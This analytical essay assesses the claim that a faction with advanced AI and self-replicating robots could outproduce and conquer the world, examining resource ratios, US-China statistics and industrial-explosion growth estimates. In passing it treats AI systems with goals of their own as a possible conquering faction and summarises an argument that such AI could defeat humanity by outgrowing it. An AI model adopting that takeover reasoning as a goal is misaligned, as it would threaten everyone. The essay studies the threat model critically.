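# The resource advantage a faction with advanced AI would need to conquer the rest of the world

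## The claim and the premises it rests on

Some writers argue that AI could allow one country or group to conquer the rest of the world by outproducing it. In their scenario, AI systems and robots take over nearly all the work in an economy, including building more robots, and production then grows much faster than it could with human workers. The first faction to reach this stage ends up with many times the resources of its rivals. One figure for this advantage is 10 to 100 times, and in the boldest version of the claim, that is enough to defeat even nuclear-armed states.

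A faction here is any unified actor: a state, an alliance, a company, a group that has seized a state, or a set of AI systems with goals of their own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. The argument depends on AGI because an economy with AGI and capable robots can build workers instead of waiting for children to grow up and learn a trade. The type of faction still matters somewhat, because a government already has territory and perhaps a nuclear arsenal, whereas a company starts with neither and is subject to a state that may object.

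### Where the figure comes from

The figure comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, beneath a post of 24 December 2022 about the uneven distribution of AI resources between states. A commenter wrote that only the United States, China and the European Union had a reasonable hope of building AGI, and that a conventional attack on any of them would quickly turn into mutually assured destruction, in which each side's nuclear weapons ruin the other. But if AGI proved controllable, the commenter expected a single winner that could probably conquer everyone else by force. The post's author asked how a winner could do that despite mutually assured destruction.

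The commenter answered that AGI changes who has the resources for a defence. Buying more intercontinental missiles is a losing strategy if human workers have to build them while the other side's robots build counter-weapons at an exponentially growing rate. The commenter wrote that missile defence is possible with "something like a 10-100 times advantage in resources over your opponent".

The commenter discussed conquest separately and gave far larger numbers. They imagined a country that had filled its entire land mass with underground factories, or had begun manufacturing on the Moon, and could therefore produce thousands or millions of times more effective weapons than the rest of the world combined. The country would simultaneously need an overwhelming number of interceptors for every nuclear delivery vehicle held by anyone else, enough robot troops to occupy all the land, and suicide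 drones to destroy the conventional armies. The commenter called this a relatively simple problem for a country with exponential resources, but offered no calculation for either figure.

The commenter's figure of 10 to 100 times is the resource advantage needed for one item on the list, the interceptors. A reader could easily mistake it for the advantage needed to conquer the world, because the two figures appear a few sentences apart. They also use different comparisons. The 10 to 100 times is relative to "your opponent", a single rival, while the larger figure is relative to everyone else combined. If a faction faces ten rivals of equal size, 10 times the resources of each only matches their combined resources, and 100 times the resources of each is 10 times their combined resources.

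The smaller figure also refers to resources and the larger one to weapons, and the two ratios can differ greatly. If a faction has 100 times its rivals' resources and spends half of them on arms, while the rivals spend 2 percent of theirs, it outspends them on weapons by 2,500 to 1. So the "thousands" may be closer to the "100" than they look, but only while the rivals keep to peacetime budgets.

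Other estimates vary even more. In another exchange on the same forum, one participant imagined a nation that acquired AGI and grew from $10 trillion of output a year to $20 or 40 trillion. This participant thought the contest would already be decided by then, because a nuclear bombardment could not destroy enough of the nation's robotic factories to prevent it from recovering. Even $40 trillion is well under half of what the world now produces. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, treats the AI systems themselves as the faction and argues that they would not need a great lead. On this account, AI no cleverer than people could win by quickly coming to rival humanity in total population and resources. The essay compares such AI to a huge and fast-growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to take down civilisation on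 this one.

These numbers cannot all be estimates of the same thing. Much of the spread comes from how each writer defines winning, and some comes from different guesses about how far surprise or cunning could substitute for greater resources.

### What "conquest" covers

The winning position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve "complete world domination". The entry adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The definition therefore specifies the outcome but not how large a lead is needed to achieve it. A hundredfold advantage might be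 decisive against rivals without nuclear weapons but not against rivals with nuclear-armed submarines.

"Domination" could mean coercing rivals, disarming them, occupying them or eliminating them, and each of these could require a different ratio of resources.

Coercion makes rival governments and armies obey while leaving them in place. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses the forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AGI could nullify nuclear deterrence. A nation in that position could dictate terms to everyone else, perhaps demanding tribute under threat of annihilation, or it could annex large parts of the globe. Collecting tribute does not require garrisons, and it may not require a war if a much richer faction can buy enough influence in other countries' politics to get what it wants. But wealth alone does not reliably coerce a nuclear state. By most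 estimates the American economy is several hundred times the size of North Korea's, which exceeds the 10-to-100 figure for a single opponent, yet North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the faction has to destroy, seize or neutralise its weapons and then stop it from building more. The fraction of weapons that escapes matters more than the total, because a handful of surviving warheads can still destroy cities. More resources allow more searching and more interceptors, but no simple rule converts a ratio of resources into a fraction of warheads found.

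Occupying territory takes resources beyond those needed to win battles. The amount needed grows with the land and population under control, and the need lasts for as long as the population resists. A faction could win every battle and still find the occupation too demanding to sustain.

Eliminating a population may take less than occupying its territory, since there would be no survivors to police. *AGI and war*, a LessWrong post, argues that AGI also removes an old economic reason for sparing a conquered people, namely that they do useful work. In its example, the United States annexes Mexico, kills the whole population, "meat and silicon alike", and runs copies of its own AGIs in their place. The conqueror gains the natural resources and keeps the benefits of trade, because the replacement population produces about as much as the old one did. This argument concerns motive and leaves open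 whether the attack would succeed. If anything, aiming for elimination makes success harder against a nuclear power, because a government that expects its people to die whatever it does has no reason to hold back any weapon, while one that faces a demand for tribute might well prefer to pay.

### The argument in seven premises

The commenter's picture of world conquest depends on seven premises:

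1. Automation makes production grow exponentially.
2. One faction gets far ahead before its rivals copy the technology.
3. The faction can turn its extra output into usable military force.
4. That force defeats the rivals' conventional armies.
5. It also stops their nuclear retaliation.
6. The faction can move its forces across the planet and hold territory with them.
7. Rivals do not act first.

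Occupying the whole world requires all seven premises to be true. Lesser goals require fewer, since a faction that only wants tribute may never have to defeat an army in the field or hold territory. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all seven would be true a little under half the time. At 80 percent, they would all be true about one time in five. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates. The premises also affect one another. For example, slower growth gives rivals more time to copy the technology and to attack.

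The premise about growth rests on a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which build more again. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform physical production, describes this loop. Production grows exponentially if each doubling takes about as long as the one before. The premise would be false if some input that robots cannot multiply, such as a scarce mineral or the permission of human authorities, made each doubling take longer than the last. Even if the premise is true, it could have little effect if growth hit a ceiling after a few doublings. One sceptic in the forum debates thought the necessary AI capabilities were closer to 20 years away than 5, and warned that people underestimate how long it takes to build things even with automation. A late start would not rule out exponential growth, but it would give rivals more time to act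 before growth begins.

Growth alone does not give a faction a lead, because its rivals may grow too. Suppose a follower starts one year behind the leader and then grows at the same rate. If factories double once a year, the leader will always have only twice as many as the follower. For a one-year head start to give the leader 100 times as many, factories would have to double about every eight weeks. Fast copying would therefore make the second premise false unless doubling times were very short or the leader could keep growing faster than its followers.

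RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled this kind of contest by comparing rival blocs on how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap grows irreversibly, which RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. The gap can grow this way because leading AI speeds up further AI research, or because widespread use brings in money for further investment. RAND presents its simulations as a way to explore assumptions, since many of the key factors remain deeply uncertain, so they don't establish which outcome to expect. A decisive economic advantage is a lead in growth, and it becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the remaining premises hold.

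The argument also assumes that a faction can turn industrial output into military force, which may be easy for a state with an arms industry. Evidence against this premise would be a faction that had an enormous industrial lead but could not design, test and field weapons while the lead lasted, or whose advantage lay in goods with little military use. Even a company with the best robots in the world might fail at this step if its government noticed the weapons and took them away.

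A faction with a large amount of usable force would probably defeat conventional armies. Wars that a far richer side lost would be evidence against this, but only if that side committed its resources and lost anyway. A rich country that withdrew because it decided the war was not worth fighting lost because of its motives, which a faction bent on conquest might not share.

The premise about nuclear retaliation is the most important, because the 10-to-100 figure originated with it. Whether a defence works depends on how much damage the faction will accept. If it will not risk losing a single large city, a defence fails if it lets even one warhead through. Forum writers who favour the claim assume a much tougher faction, with bunkers for every citizen and factories spread so widely that no bombardment could stop their repair. The premise is false if rivals can get more warheads through than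 the faction is willing to absorb, whatever it spends on defence. Defenders have long had to pay more for each interceptor than attackers pay for another missile, and robot labour would have to overcome that disadvantage.

LawAI separately suggests that nuclear arsenals might resist interference by AGI, partly because the weapons and their deployment systems are relatively unsophisticated; the first bombs contained no computing equipment. This is an objection to disabling arsenals through their electronics, but it does little to undermine the commenter's plan to shoot the missiles down in bulk.

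The premise about movement and control is that the faction can send its forces abroad and keep them there. Factories under one continent, or on the Moon, are far from most of the land the robot troops have to occupy. The premise fails if transport becomes the bottleneck, or if holding a hostile population uses up forces faster than the faction can replace them.

The last premise is that rivals will not stop the leader before it is able to conquer them. The commenter reasoned that the only correct move for a faction with a large but temporary lead is to attack, since waiting would let rivals catch up and perhaps impose their own values on the future. The post's author replied that the capacity for conquest would probably not appear overnight, and that frightened rivals could apply the same logic and strike first. The premise would be false if a state bombed or sabotaged the leader's industry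 in time. It might still hold, even without missile defence, if the leader already has nuclear weapons. A rival that strikes early would then risk losing its cities at once, and it may prefer to wait and hope that the leader never attacks.

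## What a resource ratio measures

Saying that a faction has ten times the resources of its opponents doesn't specify which resources, which opponents, or what period. The 10-to-100 figure appeared in a comment on the forum post *Uneven resource distribution*, which lists skills, knowledge, computing power, industry, people and education among the resources for AI. The commenter seems to have had factories and weapons in mind instead. A country can lead on some of these and trail badly on others, as the United States and China both do today.

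### From a ratio to a share of the world

The resource ratio, R, is a faction's resources divided by those of everyone else combined. The faction's share of the world total is R/(1+R). When R is 1, the faction has half of the total. When R is 10, it has 91 percent, and when R is 100, it has 99 percent. Raising R from 10 to 100 adds only eight percentage points to the faction's share, but it cuts everyone else's from 9 percent to 1 percent.

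If a country has 25 percent of the world's resources and everyone else has 75 percent, R is 1/3. To raise R to 10, the country has to grow 30-fold relative to everyone else, which is 4.9 doublings. Raising it to 100 takes 300-fold relative growth, or 8.2 doublings. If the rest of the world doubles in the meantime, the country itself has to grow 60-fold for R to reach 10. How long this takes depends on how fast each side grows.

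Measured by income, the United States is close to the position in this example. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article on how AI could concentrate power, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company with exactly 1 percent would need ten doublings to reach an R of 10, and more than thirteen to reach 100. An alliance with half the world's output would need 3.3 doublings to reach 10 and 6.6 to reach 100.

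A tenfold lead over a single rival gives an R well below 10. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's. If it grew 6.5-fold while every other economy stood still, the United States would have ten times China's output but only 2.3 times the output of the rest of the world combined, or 69 percent of world output.

### The United States and China compared

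Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is the usual starting point. Коваленко, in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, reports International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections, at market exchange rates, of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, out of a world total of $123.6 trillion. Many things cost less in China, so economists also compare countries at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Statistics Times (2026) makes both comparisons from the same set of projections and shows the United States ahead by $11.2 trillion at market rates and China ahead by $11.7 trillion at purchasing power parity. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at purchasing power parity at $222.8 trillion, which makes China's share about 20 percent and the American share about 14 percent.

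Neither method is right for every military purpose, because a government pays local prices for soldiers and domestically made goods but world prices for imported advanced components.

Manufacturing is closer to what the commenter was describing. China accounts for somewhat under 30 percent of the world's manufacturing value added (the value of what factories produce minus what they pay for materials and parts), and the United States for about 17 percent. China also uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States (Heffernan 2026, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). Comparing electricity use requires no exchange rate, but a kilowatt-hour counts the same whether it heats a house or runs a production line.

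China and the United States are furthest apart on the machines an automated economy would need. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States almost 38,500. The United States leads on AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The United States also has the larger military budget. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion.

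| Measure | US share of world | China's share of world | Leader of the two | Leader's R against the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market exchange rates, 2026 | 26% | 17% | US, 1.5 times | 0.35 |
| GDP, purchasing power parity, 2026 | 14% | 20% | China, 1.4 times | 0.24 |
| Manufacturing value added | about 17% | about 28% | China, about 1.6 times | about 0.4 |
| Electricity use | about 14% | about a third | China, over 2 times | about 0.5 |
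| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 6% | 59% | China, 9 times | 1.4 |
| AI computing power, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | US, 7 times | 2.6 |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | US, 2.8 times | 0.5 |

Neither country is near an R of 10 on any of these measures. To reach it, the United States would need about two more doublings relative to everyone else in AI computing power, almost five in GDP, and more than seven in yearly robot installations. It could reasonably be considered most of the way there if computing power will determine everything else. But if factories will be the constraint, China is much more relevant, and it is doubtful that either country is close.

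Even a single row can depend on the unit of measurement. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips.

### Stocks and yearly flows

GDP and military spending are flows, meaning amounts per year, but armies fight with stocks of weapons that a country accumulates over many years. Suppose two sides start with 1,000 aircraft each, and one then builds 1,000 a year while the other builds 100. After a year the first side has 2,000 aircraft against 1,100, a lead of 1.8 to 1. After five years its lead is 4 to 1. If neither side loses or scraps any aircraft, the lead keeps growing but never reaches 10 to 1, the ratio of their production rates.

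Fast growth shrinks this lag. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, the last twelve months of sales account for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, so whoever dominates sales soon dominates the stock. 何 reports that the American share of new computing power was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent of the total accumulated since 2022.

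Robots accumulate more slowly than chips. Factories added just over 600,000 in 2025, bringing the world stock to 5 million. China took 59 percent of the new robots but has only about 40 percent of the stock. Its total of around 2 million comes from IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In an industrial explosion, robots would accumulate more like chips, and most of the stock would always have been built within the last few doublings.

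The difference matters most for nuclear weapons. The United States already has more than twelve times Russia's yearly output, which is about $2.5 trillion at market rates. But Russia inherited most of the Soviet arsenal and has about as many warheads as the United States. As with North Korea, the lead in income does not remove weapons that already exist. The richer side would first have to turn that income into a stock of defences.

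### Whose resources count

The shares above count everything inside a country's borders as though its government could use all of it. This is a strong assumption even for states, and it does not hold when the faction is a company.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power by owner. Google's estimated share is roughly a quarter, which gives it an R of 1/3, about the same as the United States has in GDP. Five American companies together own over 70 percent. But Google doesn't decide how all its chips are used, because it rents some of its capacity to other firms, including the AI developer Anthropic. Governments can also cut off the electricity to the data centres in their territory.

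China's share also depends on what the estimate includes. By the same estimates, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips are equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of all China's computing power.

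Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar mismatches across the 137 elements into which they divide the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have nine recorded positions in the chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection establishes that the government has control. Control is what matters to a faction planning a war. A state that seized every foreign-owned plant on its territory might raise its R immediately, then lose some of the gain when parts stopped arriving.

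### Gross and net resources

Political scientists have long needed a single number for national power, and the one they have used most is the Composite Index of National Capability. The index comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to compile data on wars since 1816. It takes a country's share of the world total for six things and averages them with equal weight:

- total population
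- urban population
- military personnel
- military expenditure
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption

China scores well above the United States on this index, mainly because it has more people, produces more steel and uses more energy. The index also ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that results like these come from counting gross resources, such as population and GDP, without subtracting a country's liabilities. These liabilities include the costs of production, of feeding and caring for the population, and of keeping order at home and defending the borders. He proposes measuring net resources, which are what remains for use against other countries. China's economy, for example, was far larger than Britain's at the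 time of the First Opium War (1839–42), but most of its output went to keeping hundreds of millions of people alive, and Britain won.

Nobody has full balance sheets for every country over two centuries, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a proxy. GDP stands for size and GDP per head for efficiency. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of his later book, describes GDP per head as his stand-in for military efficiency in particular.

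Beckley tested the proxy against the outcomes of international disputes and wars over roughly the past two hundred years. The side that was ahead on it won more often than the side that was ahead on GDP alone or on the Composite Index, though none of the three indicators was right every time. This is decent evidence that efficiency matters as well as size. This kind of test records which side was ahead, so it is much weaker evidence about how far ahead a side had to be to win. The record also excludes rivals that gave way before any dispute began, and those may have faced the most lopsided odds.

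With current figures, the proxy, which is the best-tested measure, gives the United States nearly ten times China's score at market exchange rates, but only about twice its score at purchasing power parity. Almost nobody would infer from the tenfold figure that the United States could conquer China, its largest rival. The scores don't measure resources a government could spend, since a country that doubles its GDP while its population stays the same quadruples its score. The assessment of China is also contested. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has returned the world to a balance between two leading powers.

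### Mobilisation

Two countries with the same net resources can still put very different amounts into a war. The ratio of their military spending is the ratio of their GDPs multiplied by the ratio of the shares of GDP they spend on the military. At equal GDP, a country that spends 40 percent of its output on war spends ten times as much as one that spends 4 percent.

Ukraine is a current example of the higher figure. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025, or 40 percent of GDP, up from 3.7 percent in 2016. Britain's economy is nearly eighteen times as large, but it spent about the same amount, $89.0 billion, or 2.4 percent of GDP. Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, but Russia outspent Ukraine by only 2.3 to 1 because it devoted 7.5 percent of GDP to its military. Even that ratio overstates the gap, since SIPRI counts financial military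 aid to Ukraine as spending by the donor.

If the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on its military in 2025, its budget would have been about $12 trillion, more than six times what the rest of the world actually spent. That would have taken the country more than halfway to an R of 10 in military spending without any robots. But the advantage would last only until other countries responded. If they all spent 40 percent of GDP too, the American R would fall to about a third, the same as its R in GDP.

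A tenfold GDP advantage, the lower end of the 10-to-100 range, may therefore give a faction no advantage in military spending. If the faction spends 4 percent of its GDP on arms, its opponents can match it by spending 40 percent of theirs, which is 16 times the world average of 2.5 percent. With a hundred times their GDP, the faction would still outspend them ten to one. The opponents can make such an increase only once, since no country can spend more than its whole output for long. They would also need time to turn the new money into weapons.

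Automation could raise the maximum share of output that the leader can devote to weapons. Suppose that people consume 60 percent of a country's output before automation. If output then grows 30-fold and their consumption stays the same, it takes up only 2 percent. Nearly all the rest is available for machine upkeep, new factories and weapons. But these uses compete, since a robot that is building interceptors isn't building more robots. A faction that wants the largest possible R later therefore has to stay relatively lightly armed now, unless it is growing so fast that a small share of its output already provides enough weapons.

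### Measures per head when machines do the work

Beckley's proxy uses GDP per head because countries with high output per person have historically tended to have better technology, better-trained soldiers and more left over after feeding everyone. If machines do the work, output per person no longer indicates these advantages, because it depends mostly on how many machines and how few people a country has.

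Both measures give strange results when machines replace people. A country whose output grows 30-fold with a constant population sees its score on the proxy rise 900-fold. If robots count as people and also multiply 30-fold, output per head doesn't change and the score rises only 30-fold. A faction made up entirely of AI systems would have no human population to divide by. The Composite Index can instead understate a machine faction's power, because three of its six components count people. A faction that controlled all the world's steel, energy and military spending, but had no citizens or human soldiers, would score exactly one half. That corresponds to an R of 1, or parity with a human population that had none of those resources.

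Robot statistics already show a mild version of this. According to another IFR release, the United States has more industrial robots per factory worker than China, and South Korea has 1,220 for every 10,000 workers, over seven times China's 166. Robot density is useful for judging how far a country has automated its existing jobs, but it would be a poor guide to which country could build the most drones.

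The idea of net resources holds up better than the proxy for it, because machines also consume resources. They use electricity, break down, wear out and need guarding. If a faction's robots spend half their time repairing and replacing one another, only half of their gross output is available for anything else. A faction with ten times its opponents' gross output could therefore have a considerably smaller lead in usable output, or a larger one if its opponents still have to feed billions of people.

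Ownership of the first machines may also matter for a long time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had a small or at least unpredictable effect on today's world, but that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. Human labour has probably helped keep old fortunes from lasting, because workers everywhere can earn an income without owning much. Once machines supply the labour, that income goes to whoever owns the machines. A country with a large, skilled workforce but few robots could then look strong on every traditional measure until shortly before it fell behind.

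## How automation and robotics could multiply production

How quickly a country with few robots would fall behind depends on how quickly its rivals' robots could multiply. *The industrial explosion* is one of the few attempts to estimate that growth rate. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it in 2025 as a rough note and warned that they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

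Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can already do cognitive work as well as the best people. Physical production would still change more slowly than software, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

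### AI directing human workers

Workers could wear phones or similar devices with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them, give advice in real time and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains from this:

- About 2 from better individual work. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and AI coaching could bring most people close to that level.
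- About 3 from better management, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- About 2 from extra manual workers, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. They think production could rise this much within a few years.

The estimate may be somewhat high. Top firms probably owe part of their lead to good workers, so multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better firms may count some of it twice. Extra workers also need tools, and by a common rule of thumb in economics, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output only about 1.5-fold. But a reader of the note objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, in which case coaching could bring more than a twofold gain.

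The full tenfold gain would give a country with a quarter of world output an R of 3.3, not 10, even if output elsewhere stayed the same. Rivals could probably copy the method, since it needs little more than phones and software.

### Robots that build robots

Once people are working as well as they can, further growth requires machines that can do physical work. Mines, factories and robots would together need to make everything in their network, but no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a network could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if there were abundant skilled AI labour to run it.

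Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate how long existing factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the note). If all that output had been new factories and machines, it would have equaled the existing capital in about two years. Factories take time to build and people currently do much of the work, but automated plants could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, so they settle on an estimate of a year or less.

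This calculation leaves out consumption. One of them acknowledged in a reply to a reader that the economy now reinvests only about 20 percent of its output, while the estimate assumes 100 percent. A simple growth equation shows how much difference this makes. Let *v* be the output per year from each dollar of capital, *s* the share of output that goes into new capital, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows at a rate of *sv − d*, and its doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. The American figures give a *v* of 0.48. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and new machines start work immediately, the doubling times are:

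| Productivity of capital | 100 percent reinvested | 20 percent reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 1.6 years | 15 years |
| Three times the present level | 6 months | 2.9 years |

The faction's willingness to invest therefore matters more than a threefold improvement in its factories. A government set on conquest might force investment far above 20 percent, but a company that has to pay dividends and supply customers might not.

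Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its construction cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, with twice the average worker's skill, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, when they now take one or two years. Factory owners also spread construction costs over perhaps ten years of production, which they couldn't do if the factory had to reproduce itself in one year. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour then shortens it to about a year.

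Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight, which seems right. The $240,000 is based on wages in a world where workers are scarce, and the price of labour would fall as robots multiplied.

The note is also inconsistent about its conclusion. The main text gives an initial doubling time of around a year, while the appendix concludes that it is "a few years, rather than months or decades". A country with a quarter of world output would need 8.2 doublings to reach an R of 100, which would take about eight years if each doubling took one year and 25 years if each took three.

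### Shulman's payback times

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about these questions for about two decades, expects faster growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he considers how soon each kind of machine would recover the money or energy used to make it.

He estimates that an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that costs about $30,000, has roughly the computing power of a human brain. A skilled professional paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip that could do the same work would pay for itself in under two weeks of continuous running. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and one with good enough software could replace several factory workers. He expects a much larger industry to improve robots enough that they would pay for themselves in well under a year.

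For power, Shulman measures inputs and output in energy instead of money. The best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in less than a year, and some thin-film panels in sunny deserts do so in about eight months. This comparison is more reliable than the one for chips because it doesn't depend on wages.

As Shulman acknowledges, these payback times are too short for an industry that is doubling rapidly, because they spread the cost of each factory over years of production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. If it had charged customers for all of that plant in one year, its prices would have had to rise about 2.4-fold. AI chips that did skilled professional work would easily be worth the higher price. Solar panels have less room for a price increase,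 so Shulman relies on further progress. The price of solar power has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. He thinks roughly another tenfold improvement would eventually make a one-month doubling time possible.

Shulman's estimate of one month is compatible with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year, because the shorter estimate includes advances that nobody has made yet, while the longer one applies to machines that engineers already know how to build.

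### How fast growth could become, and its ceiling

Robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, which would let their number grow faster. In the industries Davidson and Hadshar review, production usually has to double between one and ten times before costs halve. Computer chips improved far faster, and the economy as a whole needed about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

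Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and this doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years in total, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The country with a quarter of world output would then reach an R of 100 in about five years instead of eight. But if this pattern continued, the number of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, which is impossible. Some limit must end the pattern before then, but the experience curve doesn't show when.

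Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest doublings could come from very small machines. Small objects take less time to build, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to absorb material. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain and moving parts can reproduce very quickly, though this doesn't establish that something so small could rebuild a steelworks. Machines might double more slowly than these organisms, or faster, since evolution may have missed faster designs.

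Energy sets a clearer limit on production. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. That is roughly one robot for every 1.5 square metres of land. Shulman thinks people could use 5 to 10 percent of incoming sunlight before waste heat became a serious problem, which is about 1,000 times the energy the world uses now, or ten doublings.

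A faction confined to its own territory has less room to grow. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface. A tenth of the sunlight falling there would supply about 130 times the country's present energy use, or seven doublings. The country could go somewhat further with nuclear power, solar panels at sea or more efficient machines. An R of 10 is well below this limit, and an R of 100 is close to it. To outproduce the rest of the world by a factor of thousands or millions, a faction would probably need to expand into space, which may be why the forum commenter mentioned factories on the Moon.

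Growth would slow before it reached the ceiling. Under logistic growth, the standard model for populations with limited room, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth when the population reaches a tenth of its maximum, and by half when it reaches half. The early doublings would therefore look almost exactly exponential, so a rival watching them could learn very little about where growth would stop.

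### When some work still needs people

All these doubling times assume that robots can do every necessary job. If people still have to do some of the work, the size of the workforce limits production.

Suppose that people must do a share *h* of the work, measured in hours, and machines can do the rest. Each unit of output then takes only *h* times as much human labor as before. If all the workers move to the jobs that machines can't do, they can produce 1/*h* times as much. Output can rise at most tenfold with 90 percent automation (*h* = 0.1) and 100-fold with 99 percent (*h* = 0.01).

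The gain from automating 90 percent of jobs comes entirely from moving the displaced workers into the remaining jobs. If only the 10 percent who already did those jobs kept doing them, output would not rise, however many robots there were. If half of the displaced workers could learn those jobs, output could rise 5.5-fold. AI coaching might raise the limit further. If all the displaced workers moved and coaching made people six times as productive at the remaining jobs (the product of Davidson and Hadshar's factors for better work and better management), output could rise 60-fold.

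The formula also assumes fixed proportions, so that each unit of output always needs the same mix of human and machine work. In practice, producers use more of whatever is cheap. If robots are plentiful and human mechanics are scarce, a factory might scrap a broken robot instead of repairing it. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed. In a standard model where all tasks are equally important, the limit becomes (1/*h*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ):

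| Share of work that people must do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 1 percent | 100 times | 460 times | 10,000 times |

If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. The result is therefore extremely sensitive to σ, which nobody can measure for an economy that doesn't exist yet. But some tasks have almost no substitutes. For example, if only people can certify that a reactor is safe to start, extra robots won't get it started any sooner.

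One participant in the forum debates used the same arithmetic to argue that if a model could control robots for 90 percent of the steps in mining and manufacturing, humanity would have ten times its present resources, and that at 99 percent it would have 100 times. The participant acknowledged ignoring the cost of land and intellectual property.

These multiples match the 1/*h* limit under fixed proportions, but the participant presented them as the expected result. The participant also counted steps instead of hours. The last 10 percent of steps are likely to be the most awkward, and if they took 30 percent of the hours, output could rise only 3.3-fold.

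Under fixed proportions, a country with a quarter of world output would have to grow 30-fold to reach an R of 10, which requires automating 96.7 percent of the work. An R of 100 requires automating 99.7 percent. The faction could therefore end up somewhat or overwhelmingly ahead of the rest of the world, depending on how much of the hardest few percent of jobs it can automate.

### Making every input

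Any other essential input that the faction can't multiply would limit production just as human labour does. A factory system can keep growing exponentially only if it makes all its own inputs, a property called closure, or if its outside suppliers grow equally fast. If robots could make every robot part except the bearings, and the supply of bearings grew by 5 percent a year, robot production would soon grow by only 5 percent a year too.

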